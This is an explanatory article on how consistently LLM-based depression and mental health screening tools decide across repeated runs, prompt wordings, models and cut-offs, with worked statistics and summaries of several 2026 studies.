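Suppose that a tool flags a particular person with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. Two runs can disagree in two ways. The tool can flag and then clear the person, which has probability p(1 − p), or clear and then flag the person, which has probability (1 − p)p. Adding these gives the two-run disagreement:

two-run disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

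If a person screens positive with probability p on each run, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). With p = 0.9, that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The probability can't go above 50%, which it reaches when the person is equally likely to screen positive or negative.

With more runs, it is easier to start from the chance that all the runs agree. All R runs flag the person with probability p^R, and all R clear the person with probability (1 − p)^R. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one conflict:

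chance of any inconsistency in R runs = 1 − p^R − (1 − p)^R

| Chance of a flag per run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 83% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 41% | 65% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The inconsistent-case rate is the share of people who do not get the same valid decision in every run. It rises with the number of runs, even if the tool stays the same, because each extra run is another chance for a different decision or an invalid output. A developer could therefore lower the rate just by running the test fewer times, so two rates are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs.

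Two-run disagreement has no such problem and is also easier to interpret: it is the chance that a patient would have got the opposite decision if the clinic had pressed the button again. To estimate it from R runs, count the pairs of runs that disagree. If the tool flagged a person in m of R runs, the share of disagreeing pairs is

2m(R − m) / (R(R − 1))

If the tool flags someone in 9 of 10 runs, 9 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree, or 20%. The average of this share over everyone tested is the tool's two-run disagreement. Lin uses an equivalent formula to compare tools set up in different ways, rather than repeated runs of the same tool.

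### The student study, ten times over

Yang and colleagues tested whether their two best configurations, GPT-5.4 mini with two worked examples and Gemini with four, repeated their own answers. They submitted the third-year students' questionnaire profiles ten times at a temperature of 0.1. They also drew a sample of 400 of these students, with the same proportions of each sex and of depression scores above the cut-off as the full group, and ran each model on it five times at a temperature of 0 and five times at 0.1.

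| Students with inconsistent results | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3 Flash preview |
|---|---|---|
| 2,258 students, 10 runs, temperature 0.1 | 532 (23.6%) | 34 (1.5%) |
| 400 students, 5 runs, temperature 0.1 | 66 (16.5%) | 3 (0.8%) |
| 400 students, 5 runs, temperature 0 | 62 (15.5%) | 4 (1.0%) |

GPT-5.4 mini was about equally inconsistent on the 400 students and on the full group. Its results seem better on the 400 students, but it had five runs there instead of ten, which left half as many chances for its answers to differ. The published average margin between flags and non-flags per student is enough to calculate how often two runs disagree about the same student. That rate is about 8% for the five runs at 0.1 and between 7.7% and 9.7% for the ten runs. For Gemini it is below 1%.

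Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0 made little difference. The inconsistent-case rate fell by one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 2.3. A large change was unlikely, since a temperature of 0.1 already removes most of the randomness in the draws. But the result suggests that most of GPT-5.4 mini's remaining variation came from somewhere else, and that a developer can't fix it by changing the temperature.

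Most of the variation affected students near the cut-off, a probability of 0.5, at which the software flagged them. Yang and colleagues grouped students by how far the median of their ten probabilities lay from this cut-off. Results were inconsistent for all 47 students within 0.05 of it, 118 of the 129 students between 0.05 and 0.10 away, and only 51 of the 1,497 students at least 0.20 away.

That pattern also helps to explain why Gemini was so steady. It avoided the middle and gave no student a probability within 0.05 of the cut-off, so small changes in its probabilities rarely changed a decision. But its probabilities were less accurate than those of GPT-5.4 mini. On the same students, they differed from the observed frequencies by 0.151 on average, compared with 0.113 for GPT-5.4 mini.

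To check for changes over time, Yang and colleagues compared calls from April 2026 with calls from August. The decisions agreed for 96.8% of cases with GPT-5.4 mini and 98.3% with Gemini. The GPT figure is higher than the roughly 90% to 92% agreement expected between two single runs on the same day, presumably because the comparison combined several runs from each period. For Gemini, a change in 1.7% of decisions is more than its usual run-to-run variance would produce, so the service may have changed slightly. Yang and colleagues do not claim that the model behind each name stayed the same, and outsiders cannot check.

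### Scores that move: the ICC and the standard error of measurement

For a tool that gives a score, a count of changed decisions leaves out how far the score moved. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people and not from repetition:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between runs)

If the variance in scores is 18 between people and 2 between runs of the same person (invented figures), the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 18/(18 + 2), or 0.90. On a widely used scale, values below 0.50 are poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good, and above 0.90 excellent.

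The ICC has no units, so it doesn't tell a clinician how many points a score might move. The standard error of measurement does:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − ICC)

SD is the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the scores. With an SD of 4.5 points and an ICC of 0.90, the standard error of measurement is 4.5 × √0.10 = 1.4 points. With an ICC of 0.36, it is 4.5 × √0.64 = 3.6 points. Two runs on the same person will differ by less than 2.77 standard errors about 95% of the time, which is 3.9 points for the higher ICC and 10 points for the lower one. On a HADS subscale, where the usual cut-off is 8 out of 21, a possible swing of 10 points makes a single score nearly useless.

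The ICC also depends on who is in the sample. If the tool with a run-to-run variance of 2 is tested on people who are all mildly unwell, and their scores have a total variance of only 4, its ICC falls to 0.50 even though its run-to-run variance hasn't changed. A sample that mixes healthy volunteers with severely ill inpatients will give a higher ICC than the same tool would get with patients in a waiting room, so a study should report the standard error as well.

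Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, applied the ICC to scores estimated from speech. Their 111 participants in Scotland had each recorded one to two minutes about daily life during the Covid-19 lockdown and filled in the HADS on the same day. The spread of their HADS depression scores was 4.5 points, the figure in the example above. Each recording had four transcripts, one made by a person and three by versions of Whisper. The Whisper versions had word error rates (the proportion of words wrong, missing or added) of 8.6% to 10.1%. Three small open models each estimated the person's anxiety and depression scores three times from each transcript, at a temperature of about 0.7.

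Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma-2-9B were consistent whichever transcript they read, with an ICC between 0.890 and 0.925 for Phi-4 and between 0.947 and 0.964 for Gemma. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.75 for anxiety and 0.82 for depression on the human transcripts, but only 0.36 and 0.38 on those with a word error rate of 10.1%. A team that had tested repeatability only on clean transcripts would have passed Llama, even though its answers were much less repeatable on the kind of transcript a clinic would use.

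Loweimi and colleagues conclude that transcription errors amplify the randomness in Llama's answers. That may be right, but a fault in one run could also lower the ICC, even without transcription errors. The three Llama runs were supposed to be identical, so none should have scored people higher or lower overall. Yet on the worst transcripts, a statistical test found systematic differences between the runs (p = 0.04 for anxiety and 0.03 for depression). These differences may be due to chance, since the study included 24 such tests.

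The models also had to list words from the transcript that had influenced each score. Loweimi and colleagues compared the lists using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words on both lists divided by the number of different words across the two. If one run lists "tired", "alone" and "worry" and the next lists "alone", "worry" and "sleep", the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Between runs of the same model, the similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 for anxiety and from 0.21 to 0.62 for depression, well below the agreement in scores. Different models agreed even less on the words (0.07 to 0.25), although their scores correlated at up to 0.87.

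Reasons that change between runs are a practical problem for any tool that displays them. A clinician who reads "flagged because of: alone, tired" will naturally ask the patient about loneliness, but another run might have produced the same score with a different list. Roughly a fifth of the evidence Llama cited consisted of phrases that were not in the transcript, such as "social withdrawal". Loweimi and colleagues suggest showing only words that appear in the transcript and that several runs or models cite, which seems like the minimum.

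### A high ICC beside a low kappa

For labels, such as "flag" and "no flag", researchers often report Fleiss' kappa. It measures how often runs agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of runs that agree, or one minus the two-run disagreement. If a tool flags a share f of all cases, chance agreement is f² + (1 − f)². For a hypothetical tool with a two-run disagreement of 8% that flags 30% of people, chance agreement is 0.58 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.81. If it flags only 5%, chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa falls to 0.16, although the runs disagree just as often. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because with so few flags, a large share of them must be unstable. But kappas from different tools can't be compared without knowing what share of people each tool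 flags.

Stadler and colleagues found that the ICC and kappa can differ widely. They had four models mark 122 short case summaries that medical students had written about virtual patients, using six criteria with two or three possible marks each. The study involved no real patients, but it tested repeatability directly by running each configuration five times at a temperature of 0. The ICC was always at least 0.88, while kappa was as low as 0.32.

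The published ICCs describe the average of five runs, and an average is steadier than any of its parts. The Spearman-Brown formula converts between the two:

ICC of the average of k runs = k × ICC of one run / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC of one run)

Solving it for a single run gives the third column of this table, which covers the prompts without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Published ICC (average of 5 runs) | ICC of one run | Fleiss' kappa |
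|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

A clinic that runs its tool once per patient needs the ICC for a single run, which is only moderate at 0.59. The rest of the gap probably arises because the ICC treats a change from 1 to 2 as a small error, while kappa counts it simply as a disagreement. Both measures compare the model's runs only with each other, so the gap can't come from the models marking higher or lower than human experts, which Stadler and colleagues suggest as a possible reason.

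Before accepting a high ICC, a reader should check whether it describes a single run or an average of several. If the tool outputs a flag, the ICC of the underlying score is not enough, because a half-point shift can still move someone across the cut-off.

### Newer and larger models

The models in the Loweimi and Stadler studies are small or no longer new. Few repeat tests of screening have used the newest models, but tests on related tasks show that the problem persists.

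Literature screening, in which a model decides which publications belong in a review, is the closest in form to mental health screening because it also ends in a yes-or-no decision. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports two runs of GPT-5.4 on 1,131 records under the same conditions, which disagreed on 94 records (8.3%). Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, one run kept 261 and the other 262, but the two runs disagreed on 29 of them. If those records had been patients, the two runs would have had almost the same sensitivity, yet whether 29 people were referred would have depended on which run the clinic used.

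Advice to patients varies too. Xiao and colleagues called two replies consistent if they gave the same interpretation and would lead the patient or caregiver to do the same thing, whatever the wording. GPT-5.5 Instant met that standard for 27 of the 30 repeated questions (90%), Gemini 3.5 Flash for 25 (83%) and ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro for 22 (73%). The urgency of the advice changed drastically, for example from emergency care to routine care, in one case for GPT-5.5 Instant, two for Gemini 3.5 Flash and four for Seed2.0 Pro. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports consistency of 94.0% for ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% for Grok 4.1 on 150 repeated questions about respiratory illness.

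Variation between runs can also be large enough to make comparisons between models unreliable. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports three identical rounds in which GPT-5.4 scored 75.6, 81.3 and 78.5 for backing clinical claims with exact quotations. A five-point gain from a new prompt in a single round would not have shown that the prompt was better, because the scores already varied by 5.7 points.

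Some configurations give very consistent answers. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), models rated how well chatbots had handled conversations about suicide risk, and agreement across five runs of the same model was 0.92 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. In Yang and colleagues' smaller test, Claude Haiku 4.5 with worked examples in the prompt was consistent for all 120 students. Model size and release date are poor predictors of this consistency, so each configuration needs its own test.

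### Voting and deferring

An obvious remedy is to run the tool several times and take the majority decision. With five runs, the tool flags a person if at least three runs do. If each run flags the person with probability p, the chance of a flag is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If a single run flags a person 90% of the time, a majority vote of five runs flags them 99% of the time, so voting almost removes the variation. But voting moves probabilities further from 50% in the direction they already lean. If a single run flags a person with depression 20% of the time, a vote of five flags them only 6% of the time, so the tool becomes more repeatable by missing this person more often.

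| Chance of a flag in one run | Majority of five runs | Any of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 99% | Almost 100% |

Flagging anyone whom at least one run flags has the opposite effect. It would catch the missed person 67% of the time, but someone without depression who has a 5% chance of being flagged in each run would face a 23% chance of a false alarm. In the literature study, keeping every record that either run had kept raised the number of relevant records found from about 262 to 276 of 316, and the number of records people had to read rose from roughly 500 to 548. Whichever rule a team chooses becomes part of the configuration, so the team needs to measure sensitivity and specificity again with that rule in place.

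In the student study, taking the majority answer from GPT-5.4 mini's ten runs hardly helped. It raised macro-F1 from an average of 0.730 to 0.734, and the confidence interval for the gain included zero. Most of the model's errors were the same from run to run, so voting couldn't correct them.

Averaging works better for scores because it reduces random variation without forcing a decision. It divides the standard error by the square root of the number of runs, so three runs would lower the 3.6 points in the HADS example to 2.1. Loweimi and colleagues recommend three runs. For Llama on poor transcripts, that would raise the ICC only from 0.36 to 0.63, and choosing a more consistent model would help more.

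The other remedy is to defer borderline cases, which means passing them to a person. Yang and colleagues worked out what this would cost with GPT-5.4 mini:

| Students deferred | Number deferred (of 2,258) | Inconsistent cases caught (of 532) | Inconsistent among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability within 0.10 of the cut-off | 176 (7.8%) | 165 (31%) | 17.6% |
| Probability within 0.20 of the cut-off | 761 (33.7%) | 481 (90%) | 3.4% |

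A narrow band leaves most of the problem in place, and a wide one sends a third of the students to a counsellor or back to a questionnaire. The trade-off is probably worse in practice, because the calculation used the median of ten probabilities for each student. A service that runs the tool once has only one probability, which may fall on the wrong side of the band.

Deferred people are also more likely than others to need help. Lin tested a related rule, using votes from differently configured tools rather than repeated runs, that deferred anyone on whom fewer than 80% of the votes agreed. The rule deferred 21 of 45 people who had screened positive on the questionnaire and only 22 of 104 who had not. Accuracy among the remaining people rose to 86%, but that figure excludes nearly half of the people the tool was meant to find. Deferral is safe only if somebody assesses everyone deferred,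 and a study should count those assessments as part of the tool's workload.

### Repeatable and wrong

Good repeatability is no evidence that a tool is right. A program that clears everyone has a two-run disagreement of zero, but its sensitivity is also zero. Poor repeatability does limit how accurate a tool can be. When two runs disagree about a person, one of them must be wrong, so the average error rate is at least half the two-run disagreement. For GPT-5.4 mini in the student study, that minimum was 4% to 5% of decisions, and the actual error rate was 22.6%.

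Gemini's error rate was 22.5%, with almost no variation between runs, yet it was not clearly more accurate than the less steady model. This suggests that repeatability and correctness are not closely linked. The same pattern appears in Loweimi and colleagues' results on human transcripts. Gemma's averaged depression estimates correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at 0.48, no better than those of the much less steady Llama, while Phi-4's reached 0.56.

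Repeatability and accuracy are somewhat related across a wider range of tools. Lin compared hundreds of configurations of open models and found that those whose answers agreed better between two random draws also tended to have a higher AUC (correlation 0.76). Many of the configurations with poor agreement were probably close to guessing. Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether a tool's eight symptom ratings agree with each other within a single run, was unrelated to AUC across the same configurations (correlation 0.02). A model can base all eight ratings on one general impression of the patient, so a high alpha may only reflect that impression.

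This makes a repeat test useful mainly for rejecting tools. If a tool fails, it is hardly worth paying clinicians to interview hundreds of people for comparison. A tool that passes will repeat its mistakes as consistently as its correct decisions. Gemini missed 175 of the 631 third-year students who had reached the depression cut-off, and because its decisions hardly ever change, a second run would miss nearly all of the same students.

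## Checking how far the answer depends on model, wording and cut-off

Another team with the same student data might have chosen a model other than Gemini, or worded the prompt differently, and missed a different set of students. A repeat test can't reveal this because it only runs the configuration the developers picked. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial for language researchers who use LLMs as raters, likewise explains that agreement between runs doesn't show whether another acceptable prompt or model would have given the same ratings.

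Machine learning researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where several models are about equally accurate but make different predictions about individuals. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) extends the idea to prompts that score about the same on average but produce different answers to individual questions. In screening, a patient's referral may therefore depend on a developer's undocumented choice of answer format.

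### One questionnaire, 880 configurations

Lin measured the size of the problem for depression, using 189 of the recorded interviews with "Ellie". All participants had filled in the PHQ-8 beforehand, and 57 had scored 10 or more. Lin registered the hypotheses and fixed the analysis code before comparing any output with those scores. This matters because anyone with hundreds of configurations to choose from can find an impressive one after seeing the results.

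The configurations combined these choices:

- One of 11 open models, with 1.2 to 21 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size).
- The participant's words alone, or the whole conversation.
- One of five instructions: complete the PHQ-8 for the participant, rate as an experienced psychiatrist, count only symptoms the participant explicitly reports, answer as if you were the participant, or use every cue, including tone and avoidance.
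- Eight symptom ratings added together, or one overall rating from 0 to 24. The symptom ratings used the digits 0 to 3, the letters A to D, or the same letters in reverse order.
- Two ways of reading the answer. One took the most probable option. The other took the average of all options weighted by their probabilities, so a model split evenly between 1 and 2 gave 1.5.

There are 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations of instruction, format and reading for symptom ratings, and 5 × 2 = 10 for overall ratings. Using these 40 combinations with 11 models and two versions of the transcript gives 880 configurations, each of which flagged participants who scored 10 or more.

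No participant got the same decision from all 880 configurations. For 91% of participants, between 20% and 80% of the configurations flagged them. Half of the configurations flagged one person whose PHQ-8 score was 5, well below the cut-off.

Many of these configurations were bad, with AUCs as low as 0.34, worse than guessing. Lin therefore looked separately at the 540 with an AUC of at least 0.70. Randomly chosen pairs of these still disagreed on 40% of participants. Among the 75 that also had a sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.70, disagreement fell to 12%, but a team can apply that filter only if it already knows everyone's questionnaire score.

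Lin also picked out 44 configurations that a careful team might have chosen without seeing any results. All of them used the questionnaire's or the psychiatrist's wording, digits, weighted averages and summed symptoms. Pairs of these configurations disagreed on 31% of participants on average, which is probably the fairest of the three figures.

Lin then ran the locked procedure once on 86 new interviews from the same laboratory, in which software alone controlled Ellie and produced the transcripts. Configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 again disagreed on 40% of participants.

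### Equal AUCs, 24 flags or 80

Two of the models had almost identical AUCs in their typical configurations. The table shows how each would classify 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom have a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more.

| Per 100 people | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged (of 30) | 16 | 29 |
| Missed (of 30) | 14 | 1 |
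| False alarms (of 70) | 8 | 51 |

AUC would not help a clinic choose between them, even though one would miss nearly half of the people it wants to find and the other would send most of its patients for assessment. Shifting everyone's scores by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged, as in the earlier example of six people. Lin compares a tool with such a shift to a bathroom scale whose zero is in the wrong place.

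A configuration's average over-rating relative to PHQ-8 scores closely predicted the share of people it flagged (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit). Part of this relationship is built in, because higher scores must push more people over the cut-off. Near the middle of the range, with each extra point of average over-rating, about 13 more people per 100 were flagged.

### How much of the score comes from the patient

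Variance decomposition divides the spread of scores according to where it comes from. In this invented example, two tools score the same three people.

| Invented scores | Tool A | Tool B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Ben | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| Carla | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| Average | 7 | 13 | 10 |

The variance between the three people's averages is 9 and the variance between the two tools' averages is 18, so the people account for a third of the total variance (9 out of 27) and the choice of tool for two thirds. Both tools rank the three people in the same order, but at a cut-off of 10, tool A flags only Carla and tool B flags everyone. If tool B had scored Ben above Carla, the gap between the tools would depend on the person being scored, which would add a third component to the variance, an interaction between person and tool.

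Lin did this for the 330 configurations that summed weighted symptom ratings:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model combined with answer format | 15.8% |
| Stable differences between people | 10.5% |
| Person combined with model | 8.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Everything else | 22.0% |

The standard deviation was about 2.6 points between models and 1.6 between people. Even if every variance component involving the person counts as information about the person, the total is only 31%. The figures depend on which models were included, and some of those models were tiny. When Lin left out one developer's models at a time, the variance between models ranged from 1.9 to 6.3 times the variance between people. In the 86 new interviews, models accounted for 26.2% of the variance and people for 13.0%.

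A tool's ICC, from the repeat test, compares differences between people with differences between runs. The same calculation can include every choice behind the configuration:

dependability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance from all other sources)

For a single configuration in Lin's study, this is 0.11. Averaging over all 165 configurations (11 models, five wordings and three formats) raises it only to 0.53, and no clinic would run that many for each patient.

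### Disagreeing on how many, and on whom

Suppose that out of 100 people tool A flags 30 and tool B flags 40, and that 25 people are on both lists (invented numbers). A alone flags 5 people and B alone flags 15, so they disagree about 20. Ten of those disagreements are unavoidable because B flags ten more people than A. The other ten arise because the tools chose different people. In general:

disagreement = difference in the share flagged + 2 × the smaller of the two one-sided disagreements

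Lin's configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 had 40% disagreement, of which 38 percentage points came from flagging different numbers of people and about 2 from choosing different people. Lenient configurations flagged nearly everyone the strict ones did, plus many more.

A very long list will contain almost any short one, whatever order each tool puts people in, so that result doesn't show that the problem is easy to fix. Lin therefore also made every configuration select its 57 highest scorers. Two configurations (again with an AUC of at least 0.70, and with weighted averages) disagreed on 18% of participants, and each left out 30% of the people the other selected. If a clinic with 30 assessment appointments switched tools, about nine of the people offered an appointment would change.

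These disagreements also affected people with more symptoms. At the cut-off of 10, almost half of all disagreements involved people with a PHQ-8 score of 4 or less, most of whom would merely have had an unnecessary interview. With equal numbers, two configurations disagreed on 9% of those people, but on 27% of those scoring 10 to 14 and 25% of those scoring 15 or more.

### Which choices move the answer

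Lin compared pairs of configurations that differed in one choice only. The table gives the median share of participants whose decision changed.

| The one change | At the cut-off of 10 | When both select equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 25% |
| The next larger model in the same family | 28% | 22% |
| One overall rating instead of eight symptoms | 24% | 15% |
| Symptoms nobody mentioned count as absent | 21% | 14% |
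| Answer letters reversed | 20% | 21% |
| Whole conversation instead of the participant's words | 11% | 17% |
| "You are an experienced psychiatrist" | 7% | 8% |

Some of these choices are clinical, such as whether to count unmentioned symptoms as absent. Doing so lowered the share flagged by a median of 27 percentage points, and a developer could defend either policy. Reversing the letters has no clinical meaning, yet it changed the share flagged by a median of 21 points and by as much as 85. Digits are the safer choice, with a median AUC of 0.78 for summed symptoms, compared with 0.71 for letters and 0.66 for reversed letters.

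Decisions can also depend on how the model is run. Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B again from a compressed file with a different program, and a median of 21% of decisions changed. An IT department might well make that switch to save memory without telling the clinicians.

### Resetting the cut-off with 40 local people

If most of the disagreement comes from scores that are consistently too high or too low, a clinic can correct for it by moving the tool's cut-off. Suppose 40 of its patients use the tool and fill in a PHQ-8, and 12 of them score 10 or more on the questionnaire (invented numbers). If the tool gives 32 of the 40 a score of at least 10, the clinic can raise the tool's cut-off until it flags only 12.

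Lin tested this by repeatedly drawing 40 participants at random, setting each configuration's cut-off on them, and measuring the results on everyone else. Accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between configurations fell from 40% to 20%. In the new interviews, accuracy rose from 59% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 21%. Lin added these analyses after seeing the confirmation results, so they are exploratory.

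An accuracy of 75% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that cleared everyone would have been right for 70% of these participants. The new cut-offs also missed more people. Lin tried several rules for setting them, four of which show the trade-off:

| Rule for the cut-off (40 labelled people) | Disagreement | Accuracy | Median sensitivity | Median specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
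| Keep the cut-off at 10 | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Flag as many as the questionnaire does | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Fit a line from tool scores to PHQ-8 scores | 16% | 75% | 42% | 91% |
| Keep at least 80% of the known positives | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

The rule with the lowest disagreement also missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. Tools that flag hardly anyone easily agree with each other. For screening, where someone will interview the flagged people anyway, the last rule seems the most sensible, despite its lower accuracy.

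Labelling more people doesn't remove the remaining disagreement, which was still 20% with 80 labelled people. Moving a cut-off changes how many people a tool flags but not how it ranks them, and the configurations rank people differently. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that even well-calibrated models can make conflicting predictions about the same person.

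A correction based on one set of interviews may also fail on another. Lin subtracted each configuration's average over-rating in the first 189 interviews from its scores in the 86 new ones. The median share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had screened positive on the questionnaire. Reusing the cut-offs that had matched the questionnaire's count in the first interviews worked better, flagging 37%.

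A fuller calibration can stay accurate on new interviews. Lee and colleagues' regression was about as accurate on a second test set of 86 people, whom Ellie had interviewed without a human operator, as on the first (an average error of 2.86 points). This may be partly because their transcripts were corrected by hand, while those of Lin's new interviews were automatic.

### Details that should not matter

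Facts in a patient's file that have nothing to do with the illness can also change the answer. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, invented 50 patients with 15 clinical characteristics each and asked four models for each patient's risk of psychiatric hospitalisation. They then added details such as eye color, favorite season and whether the person liked chocolate, five at a time, up to 50. They used four prompts and ran every combination five times, which produced 44,000 answers.

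Panda and colleagues measured instability as the absolute difference between a patient's average risk scores with and without irrelevant details. They report that these details shifted the risk scores and made them more variable across all models and prompts. Their results table is more mixed. Instability grew significantly with the number of details under all four prompts for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3 70B, two for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under their stricter threshold for multiple tests, the increase remained significant under one prompt for Claude and none for Gemini.

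The first five details produced the largest jump. Some of that jump could be ordinary run-to-run variance, because two sets of five runs on an unchanged file would usually differ a little too, and an absolute difference counts any change as instability. Some details on the list are also relevant to a psychiatrist, such as relationship status, exercise and skipping breakfast.

The reasons the models gave are more worrying. Having a driver's license raised one patient's risk score by 0.5 because of a "potential barrier to accessing care", which makes no sense, and donating blood lowered another's by 0.2. The size and even the direction of such effects varied from patient to patient. Nothing confirms that the stated reasons produced the scores, but a clinician would assume they did.

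Prompt wording also changed the results. A prompt demanding formal, causal logic tended to make the scores least stable, and one asking for clinical judgement made them most stable, which is a good reason to test different wordings.

Similarly, in both of Lin's sets of real interviews, people who talked more were flagged more often than their PHQ-8 scores predicted. People below the cut-off who had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress were also flagged more often than expected. The study can't establish whether the tools confuse depression with post-traumatic stress, because participants' questionnaire scores for the two were closely correlated (0.84).

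### Whether frontier models have the same problem

Lin's results may overstate the problem for the best current systems. The license on the interviews required local processing, which limited the study to open models of up to 21 billion parameters. These models answered without writing out their reasoning. Larger models ranked people better and varied less between configurations, but the share of people flagged still varied by tens of percentage points for even the largest. The reference standard was a self-report questionnaire, not a diagnosis. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the study did not test whether two psychiatrists would have agreed more often than two configurations.

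Tests of frontier models vary fewer things at once. The most reassuring result concerns question order. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models rate online comments for hate speech on a ten-question form, then reversed the order of the questions. Reversing the order had a significant effect only on the four models that ranked lowest on an index of general ability, and not on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

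A constant shift remained, however, like the one between tools A and B. Sachdeva and Boudol used a statistical model that gives each rater its own strictness. All nine LLMs flagged comments more readily than the median human rater, and LLMs from the same company sometimes differed widely.

Rewording also seems to matter less with newer models, at least on average. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, asked models to rate 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide on a four-level severity scale, and compared the answers with one psychiatrist's labels. Three detailed clinical prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave macro-F1 scores of 0.508, 0.512 and 0.526. But prompts with similar averages can still lead to different decisions about individual posts, as with Lin's matched AUCs, and the study doesn't report how often the prompts gave different answers.

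Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a much larger difference. It lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's macro-F1 on the posts from 0.562 to 0.435, but raised the same model's accuracy on 405 short statements written by clinicians from 72.1% to 76.5%. Newer models did not necessarily score higher. With the same prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 0.505 on the posts and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.520. The psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the scale and the prompt, so Krishnan and colleagues can't show that the prompt would do as well against another clinician's labels.

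The study closest to Lin's, *ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026), compared ratings of 204 real clinical interviews by five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model, with clinicians' ratings. Unlike Lin's models, these wrote a justification before every symptom score. Their depression totals correlated with the clinicians' at 0.80 to 0.85, but were off by 3.2 to 4.4 points on average.

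Part of that error was a constant shift. For the Claude model, the ICC with the clinicians was 0.83 when the calculation ignored such shifts and 0.76 when it counted them. Vail and colleagues then added detailed clinical conventions to the prompt, such as not counting insomnia with an obvious outside cause. The average error of OpenAI's open model fell from 3.2 to 2.7 points, but the error rose for two of the strongest models, from 3.3 to 3.8 for Gemini and from 3.6 to 3.9 for Claude.

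Model choice also affects accuracy when outputs are compared with a clinical diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues compared five models with clinicians' SCID diagnoses, and the models differed significantly in their accuracy for depression.

Clinicians also disagree with one another. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, 108 early-career clinicians rated three simulated interviews on 100 items, and pairs of them disagreed in 35.5% of comparisons. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were more accurate than most of the clinicians. The 35.5% isn't comparable to Lin's 40%, because rating detailed items is a different task from deciding whom to flag, but it is a reason not to treat clinicians' judgements as a fixed standard for judging software.

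### From one configuration to a tested instrument

Lin recommends checks that a small team can carry out. Together with the other studies, they suggest this order of work:

1. Fix a neutral configuration before looking at any results. The questionnaire's own wording, with answers in digits, is a good default. Lin tried to find something better by choosing, for each model, the configuration that agreed best with its own rewordings. That did no better than the neutral default, beating it in only 5 of 11 models.

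2. Reword the prompt and count the decisions that change. This works as an alarm: configurations that agreed less with their rewordings also tended to have a lower AUC (correlation 0.71). Each rewording has to keep its clinical meaning, and software that measures how similar two sentences are may miss the difference between a patient who has chest pain and one who denies it. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, kept a rewording only if each version logically implied the other, then had a second model and a clinical expert check it. They also found that changes in a model's stated confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answers, so confidence can't replace the test.

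3. Add a few irrelevant facts to some of the transcripts, and run the unchanged transcripts again alongside them. Without that comparison, nobody can separate the effect of the facts from run-to-run variance.

4. Set the cut-off on a few dozen local patients who have also completed a validated questionnaire, with a rule that suits the purpose of the tool. The result will be approximate. In Lin's tests, the share flagged after matching the questionnaire's count was typically 7 points off, and in some draws as much as 19.

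5. Freeze everything that can change the answer: the model version and its numerical precision, the software that runs it, the transcription, the prompt, the answer format and the cut-off.

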